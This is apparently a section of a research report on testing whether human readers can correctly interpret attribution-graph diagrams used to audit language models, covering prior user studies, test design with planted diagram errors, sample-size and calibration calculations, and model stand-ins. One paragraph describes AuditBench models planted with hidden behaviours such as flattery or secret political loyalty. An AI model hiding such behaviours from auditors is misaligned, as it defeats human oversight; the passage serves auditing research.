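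The participants have become less like auditors, though. Kaur and colleagues studied professional model builders in 2020, while the newer experiments mostly used students and members of the public. Those professionals still over-trusted the tools, so it would be risky to assume that auditors will avoid the mistakes that students make.

### The studies compared

A dash in the table means that the measure isn't among the study's main results.

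| Study | Readers | Task | Compared with | Accuracy | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues | 11 data scientists observed, 197 surveyed | Use tools that show the influence of each input | No control group | Few described the charts accurately | – | Over-trusted the tools |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 3,800 people | Estimate apartment prices with a model's help | Hidden or visible workings, two or eight inputs | Visible workings made large mistakes harder to correct | – | – |
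| Eidt and Feldhus | 18 computer science students | Answer questions about three displays, including a circuit graph | No group without explanations | 95–100%, all displays combined | About an hour in total | – |
| Zhou and colleagues | 125 students | Find errors in solutions to mathematics problems | Plain text | 85.6% with a graph, 73.5% with text | 57.9 and 64.7 seconds, not significant | – |
| Lim and colleagues | 50 people from university classes | Find errors in reasoning traces | Six formats | Found 52–96% of errors | – | Highest for plans and subproblems, by format only |
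| Levy and colleagues | 80 people with degrees | Identify which sentence influenced a later one | Guessing (25%) | 29% | Longer answers were no better | Expected score didn't predict accuracy |
| Lincroft and colleagues | 61 non-experts | Answer questions about language models after using a tool | An interactive tutorial | 57% against 67%, inconclusive | – | Self-ratings similar in both groups |
| Karny and colleagues | 246 people | Rate a chatbot's traits | No display, static display | Modestly better with displays, best with the changing one | Ten-minute chats for everyone | Less overconfidence with displays |
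| *Neural Transparency* | 80 people | Design a chatbot and judge its traits | No display | Misjudged 11 of 15 traits | – | Trust rose, confidence in predicting didn't |

We can't rank the tools by their accuracy figures, because the tasks were too different. A score of 95% on easy questions about a picture could reflect less skill than 50% on Levy and colleagues' test. The comparisons within each study matter more, and only Zhou and colleagues compared a graph with another presentation of the same material.

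### Liking a tool and answering correctly with it

People's opinions of a tool matched their performance in some of these studies but not in others. Students who used Zhou and colleagues' graph were the most satisfied and the most accurate. However, the pseudo-code version was rated the most engaging, and the interactive text was the format that people most wanted to use again. A developer's choice among the three could therefore depend on whether users were asked about satisfaction, engagement or willingness to use the format again.

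Lim and colleagues' results show a clearer disagreement, and not only for the popular plan format. People most often picked subproblems as the best format for locating errors and for critical evaluation. They did find most of the errors with subproblems, but they also raised more false alarms with that format than with any other.

Reported effort isn't a reliable guide to understanding either. PatchLens users reported less mental demand than Transformer Explainer users (a median of 7 against 8 out of 10), the only one of four ratings on which the groups clearly differed, but they didn't score higher on the questions. A display can feel easy because it is clear or because the reader has missed the difficult part.

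User opinions are still useful for some purposes. Complaints from ELIA's users about the main circuit graph gave the designers something to fix. PatchLens users wrote far more prompts of their own (21 of 32 wrote at least one from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group), which matters if an auditor is supposed to explore. But to claim that a tool helps people reach correct conclusions, a developer has to measure whether their conclusions are correct.

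### Interactive and static views

Interactive displays seem to have done better in several of these studies, but most of the interactive versions also contained something extra. Karny and colleagues' static chart covered only the chatbot's initial instructions, while the changing one included every later message, a history of each trait and alerts about sudden shifts. People rated the chatbot after the whole conversation, so the changing display may have done better simply because it had the relevant information.

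Zhou and colleagues came closer to a fair test because their plain and interactive text contained the same reasoning. People were 13 points better at finding the wrong step with the interactive text. Its colour and summary could have produced some of that gain, and both would work equally well in print.

ELIA provides even weaker evidence. Eidt and Feldhus report that users clearly preferred interactive views, but the displays that users praised differed in content from the ones they found confusing. They also describe the disliked heatmap as interactive in one place and group it with static pictures in another. ELIA's users may have objected to heatmaps in general. In the early PatchLens workshop, 10 of the 13 students had little or no familiarity with heatmaps.

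Studies of tutorials have also had mixed results. Lincroft and colleagues describe an experiment by Cho and colleagues in which people understood language models better after using Transformer Explainer than after reading a blog post or watching a video. They also describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that compared interactive lessons with static versions of the same content. The interactive lessons improved understanding of three topics, including fairness and data representation. On the fourth topic, language models, scores fell in every group, including the one that had no lesson.

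There is moderate evidence that a well-designed interactive display helps people more than a plain static one, but very little evidence that the interaction itself is the reason. This uncertainty hardly affects the choice of display for a full attribution graph, because a static drawing of the whole graph would be unreadable. For a tool's designer, deciding what to show first matters more, and the reactions to ELIA suggest starting with a small subnetwork instead of the whole graph.

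A static picture may be enough for a schematic with ten boxes. It also ensures that two auditors have looked at the same evidence. In the explorer, they may open different nodes and reach different conclusions without knowing why. An audit team could record every click, as Zhou and colleagues did in their experiment, so that a second auditor can see which parts of the graph the first never opened.

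## Testing whether readers can use a given diagram

Before relying on a diagram, a team can test it on people who didn't draw it. Readers see the diagram, judge claims about the model, and say how sure they are. The team then compares their judgements with known answers. A full test takes more than a hundred readers, but five can be enough to show that a diagram fails.

### Graphs with known answers

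The team needs two answer keys, one for the graph and one for the model, because a reader can read the graph correctly even when it misrepresents the model. A program can compute the answers about the graph, such as whether any route from "Dallas" to "Austin" avoids "Texas". The answers about the model have to come from interventions, or from using a model built to work in a known way.

*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* is one source of tested graphs. On its 100 questions about capitals, switching off the group for the intermediate place lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling the group's activity raised it. These results show that the group affects the answer, but not that each arrow into it is correct.

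*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to make a model with a known mechanism. Researchers can compile a simple program directly into a model's weights, or train an ordinary model in a way that forces it to follow a chosen explanation. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) annotated 84 such circuits, covering 163 components whose roles are known. The average circuit has only two components and the largest has ten, so they are good for practice questions but provide little evidence about how people cope with a crowded graph.

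Testing on models with planted behaviour is closer to a real audit. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models that each hide one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. The team testing the diagram knows what each model does but not which features cause it, so these models can only test whether readers reach the right overall conclusion. The team should also use models that were trained in different ways. An automated investigator with the best tool succeeded over 80% of the time on models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but did much worse on models that learned it from example conversations.

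Some test questions have no single right answer, because several different circuits can preserve the same behaviour, as Sheng and Fu (2026) point out in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. When they compared the important attention heads in two versions of a model, the overlap was high if they used a fixed rule to break ties between equally scored heads, but fell sharply if they broke ties at random. A reader's score on a question like "Is this head part of the circuit?" may therefore depend more on the extraction settings than on how well they read the diagram. The team should record those settings in the answer key and drop any question whose answer changes under other reasonable settings.

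Readers may also already know the answer. Khan and colleagues left out two tasks based on a famous circuit because a language model might remember the published result. People who work on interpretability will remember the Dallas graph too, so it belongs in the training session rather than the test.

### Claims and altered diagrams

If every diagram in the test is sound, a reader who believes everything gets a perfect score. Some diagrams should therefore contain a planted error, paired with a claim that the error makes look true. Here is one possible set of ten judgements, using the Dallas graph to illustrate:

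| Number | What the diagram shows | Claim | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The true connections | A true claim | Accept |
| 2 | The true connections | A claim that the diagram contradicts | Reject |
| 1 | A false arrow from "capital" to "Texas" | "The word 'capital' helps activate the Texas features." | Reject |
| 1 | The labels "Texas" and "capital" swapped | "The 'capital' features get most of their input from 'Dallas'." | Reject |
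| 1 | No shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" | "Every route from 'Dallas' to 'Austin' goes through Texas." | Reject |

A reader who accepts everything or rejects everything scores 50%. Someone who reads the diagram perfectly but never checks it scores 70%. To score higher without guessing, a reader has to look at the evidence behind the diagram.

Readers need access to evidence that exposes the planted errors. The schematic should include the false arrow and omit the shortcut, while the explorer keeps the true connections. A swapped label should appear in both, but the passages that activate each feature should stay unchanged so that anyone who opens them can catch the swap. The planted errors also need to look ordinary. For example, if the boxes print their total influence, the team has to adjust the totals around a false arrow, or readers will catch it by arithmetic.

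Each diagram should appear in its true form for some readers and in an altered form for others, because otherwise the altered diagrams might come from harder prompts. Readers should know, as an auditor would, that some diagrams may contain errors, but they should not know how many.

The claims should cover all six of the auditor's tasks, and two of the tasks need more than a choice between accept and reject. To test whether readers can spot surprises, the team can plant an odd feature, ask readers to list anything unexpected, and then count both hits and false alarms. To test whether readers can support a sentence in a report, the team can ask them to write the sentence. Khan and colleagues' marking scheme would suit these written answers. Two people independently score each explanation as wrong, partly right or right, without knowing who produced it, and the lower score counts.

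Longer tasks like these are worth the extra effort. Huang argues that graph-drawing experiments rely on simple fact-finding tasks because they are easy to control, although people use diagrams for problems that take much longer than a few seconds or minutes. A diagram could pass a test made up only of quick questions and still be no help in a real investigation.

### Four displays from one graph

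The test should compare four displays: the full graph in the explorer, the schematic, the schematic with links to the explorer, and a plain text description. The software should generate the schematic and the text from the same file, so that both present the same boxes, arrows and numbers. Zhou and colleagues did this by tagging the facts and steps of each solution once and producing all four of their formats from the tagged version.

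A fair comparison also separates what a display contains from how people move through it. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, with a language model as the reader. In each of 125 failed runs, the model had to find the step where a team of AI agents first went wrong. It succeeded in 58 runs with the raw log alone, in 63 when it received the log and a graph together in one prompt, and in 69 when it could explore the graph and open parts of the log as needed. Differences of five or six runs could easily be chance, but the design is worth copying, because someone comparing only the first and last conditions would have attributed the whole improvement to the graph.

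Each reader should normally see only one of the four displays. *Revisited Experimental Comparison of Node-Link and Matrix Representations* (2017) used this design so that what people learned from one display couldn't affect how they did with another. This design needs more people, so a team with few readers can instead show everyone all four displays, as long as each display uses different prompts and the order varies from person to person.

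The readers should be as similar as possible to the people who will use the diagram, and they need some training. Mooney and colleagues tested whether people can see stress in a network drawing. Novices who did nine practice questions with feedback were right 75% of the time, against 68% for novices who got no feedback, according to *Exploring MLLMs Perception of Network Visualization Principles* (Miller, Wallinger and colleagues, 2025). Without practice, a test of the explorer would partly measure how unfamiliar readers are with it.

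Session length is a practical problem, since ten claims would take over three hours if each took twenty minutes in the explorer. *Improved Visual Saliency of Graph Clusters with Orderable Node-Link Layouts* (2024) kept sessions under an hour and ran three small pilots to check the timing. A limit of five minutes per claim would also keep sessions under an hour here, but it would disadvantage the full graph most, so the team should report how often readers ran out of time with each display.

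For every judgement, the software should record the answer, the time taken, the reader's confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%, and everything the reader opened. The team should also set its rules for excluding participants in advance. Zhou and colleagues dropped four of their 129 participants for finishing unusually quickly or slowly. Making such choices after seeing the scores can unintentionally bias the result.

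### How many readers the test needs

Suppose the team wants to detect a rise in accuracy from 73.5% to 85.6%, the figures for plain text and the interactive graph in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. If every judgement were independent, the number needed in each group would be

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. The value $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ corresponds to the 5% level, meaning that if the displays were equally good, the test would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. The value $z_{\beta} = 0.84$ corresponds to 80% power, meaning that if the difference were really this large, the test would detect it four times in five. Putting in the numbers gives

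$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.195 + 0.123)}{0.121^2} \approx 171.$$

But ten judgements from one reader are not independent, because a careful reader tends to do well on all of them. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the variation between judgements that comes from differences between readers. If $\rho = 0.1$ and each reader makes $m = 10$ judgements, the team has to multiply the total by

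$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9.$$

That makes about 325 judgements, or 33 readers per group. With four groups, the team needs 132 people.

Asking each reader for more judgements doesn't help much. Twenty judgements each would reduce the number of readers needed per group from 33 to 25, and even unlimited judgements would only reduce it to 18. Adding readers usually helps more, as does adding graphs, because a result from only ten graphs may not hold for others.

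The number of readers needed depends heavily on the size of the difference. A team would need about 167 readers per group to detect a rise from 80.6% to 85.6%, the gap between Zhou and colleagues' interactive text and their graph. Their experiment had roughly 31 per group, so it had little chance of showing whether the graph itself helped. A team that makes three comparisons among its four displays should also use a stricter significance level for each one. Dividing the 5% level by three raises the requirement from 33 readers per group to 44.

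The test is weakest on the altered diagrams. With 33 readers judging three each, a group provides 99 judgements, enough to detect a difference of about 20 points but not much less. A team that cares mainly about planted errors should include more of them, and add true claims to keep the balance. These figures are only a starting point, since they rest on accuracies from a different kind of task. After a pilot, the team should redo the calculation with its own accuracies and value of $\rho$.

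### Equal accuracy, unequal confidence

Two displays can produce the same number of right answers and still differ in how safe they are to use. In this invented example, readers make 100 judgements with each display and get 70 right both times:

| Display | Stated confidence | Judgements | Right | Accuracy at that confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Linked | 80% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
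| Schematic alone | 80% | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Schematic alone | 95% | 60 | 44 | 73% |

Readers are 70% accurate with either display. Their average confidence is also 70% with the linked display, but it is 89% with the schematic alone, so they are overconfident by 19 points. The team should compare confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence as well as overall, because overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others.

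The Brier score combines accuracy and calibration in one number:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in judgement $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the judgement is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The linked display scores 0.20 and the schematic scores 0.25, which is what readers would get by saying "50%" every time.

The difference matters if a team uses auditors' stated confidence to decide which answers to double-check. Suppose a colleague reviews every answer given with less than 90% confidence. The colleague would see all 30 mistakes made with the linked display but only 14 of the 30 made with the schematic, and the other 16 would go into the report.

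Readers' confidence is also the fairest measure for comparing the displays on altered diagrams. A reader who has only the schematic can't discover that the shortcut is missing, so a wrong answer shouldn't count as careless reading. But that reader can know that schematics leave things out and report 60% confidence instead of 95%.

### Cheaper checks for a small team

A team that can't recruit 132 people can still learn a lot from five colleagues who didn't make the diagram. Each thinks aloud while judging a few claims, including one for which the diagram lacks an important path. If half of all such readers would notice the gap, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 32, so five misses are good evidence that most readers would miss it. Five successes are weaker evidence that the diagram works, because they are compatible with a success rate as low as 55%.

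Two variations of the test show which parts of the diagram readers rely on. In the first, the tester replaces the labels with letters and asks whether a path runs from A to F. Readers who could answer with the labels but not with the letters were probably guessing from the words. In the second, the tester removes the arrows and keeps the labels. If readers give the same explanation as before, their explanation did not depend on the arrows.

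Showing the claims to a few people without a diagram is also useful. If they get well over half right, the claims are too easy to guess, and high scores with a diagram are weak evidence that readers can use it.

Ratings take even less effort to collect. *PREVis* (2024) provides a scale for rating how readable a visualisation seems. Low ratings are a good reason to redraw a diagram before spending readers' time on it, but a high rating doesn't show that anyone would answer questions about the diagram correctly.

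### What layout metrics can stand in for

Software can count crossings and measure stress in a second, but a good score doesn't guarantee a good drawing. In *Same Quality Metrics, Different Graph Drawings*, van Wageningen and Mchedlidze (2025) gradually moved the nodes of five graphs until the drawings resembled arbitrary shapes, including a dinosaur, while keeping one or more layout metrics almost constant. This was easy to do with metrics for edge length and for the angles at each node. Stress was the hardest single metric to keep constant, and keeping both stress and crossings constant was also hard.

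The experiment didn't test readers on the distorted drawings, so it doesn't show how much harder those drawings were to use. It does suggest that a team can compare drafts of the same schematic on stress and crossings together, discard the worst, and test the rest on people. None of these metrics can detect a wrong label or a missing path, because they depend only on where things are on the page.

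### What language-model readers can stand in for

Language models are faster and cheaper to test than human readers, but they can make different mistakes even when their average accuracy is similar. Miller and colleagues gave the stress experiment to three models from 2024 and 2025. After the same training as the novices, the models got 77% to 82% right, slightly more than the novices' 75%. But when the two drawings had the same stress, people were right about half the time, while two of the models were almost never right.

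Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, provide a better way to check whether a model can substitute for human readers. They calculate how often people get each question right, do the same for the model, and correlate the two lists. They then compare this correlation with the one between two halves of the human data, which is about as high as any model could be expected to reach. None of the eight older models they tested came close to that level.

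Asking a model to pretend to be a weaker reader doesn't solve the problem. Panda (2026), in *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 take a standard test of chart reading as people with low, medium and high skill. When given the charts as images, the model got 75% right as both the low-skill and the high-skill reader, while real people average about 65%. The correlation between the model's results and how hard people found each question was between 0.23 and 0.44, and it was highest when the model wasn't asked to play a role. When given text descriptions instead, the model got nearly everything right and the correlation disappeared.

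More capable models may be even worse substitutes for human readers, because a model that finds every diagram easy can't reveal which ones are hard for people. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) argues that image models should replace many experiments on basic perception, such as how well people judge lengths or colours. It still considers human experiments indispensable for other kinds of studies, and judging a claim about a model goes well beyond basic perception. *Graph Drawing for LLMs* (2025) leaves open whether models could reliably replace people in tests of graph drawings.

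Models are still useful for piloting the test before people take it, which Miller and colleagues recommend as a way to find questions that are far too easy or too hard. If a model's answer differs from the answer key, the key may be wrong. If a model judges a claim correctly without the diagram, readers could guess the answer too. When the auditor will be a software agent, that agent is the diagram's intended reader, and the team should test it on the same altered diagrams.

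### Signs that readers are not using the diagram

Testers can often learn why a display fails from a record of what readers opened, but not from scores alone. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which turned up good evidence didn't always help their automated investigator. It sometimes hardly used the tool, couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, or drew no conclusion from the right evidence. Human readers can fail in the same ways, and each failure needs a different remedy.

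| Sign in the results | Likely problem | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Readers repeat the labels as a story and never mention an arrow or its strength. | They are guessing from the words. | Ask them to mark the path before they answer. |
| Readers accept altered diagrams as often as sound ones. | They assume the diagram is right. | Require them to open the evidence for one box. |
| Readers are very confident but never opened the full graph. | The schematic looks complete. | Print the missing share next to the answer. |
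| Readers open many features and cite irrelevant ones. | They can't tell which evidence matters. | Sort the features by influence and show fewer. |
| Readers open the right feature but draw the wrong conclusion. | They don't know what the evidence means. | Add a worked example to the training. |
| Most readers give the same wrong answer. | The drawing itself is misleading. | Redraw that part and test it on new readers. |

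A reader who says "Dallas leads to Texas, which leads to Austin" sounds as if they have understood the diagram, so it is easy to miss that they haven't traced the path. The tester can settle this by asking, "Which arrow would have to be missing for you to change your mind?" A reader who traced the path can point to the arrow.

The team should set its standard for passing before it sees any results. For example, it might require that at least 80% of readers with the linked display notice the missing path, and that overconfidence stays below 10 points. If a diagram fails and the team redraws it, the next test needs new readers and new graphs, since the first group knows where the errors were.
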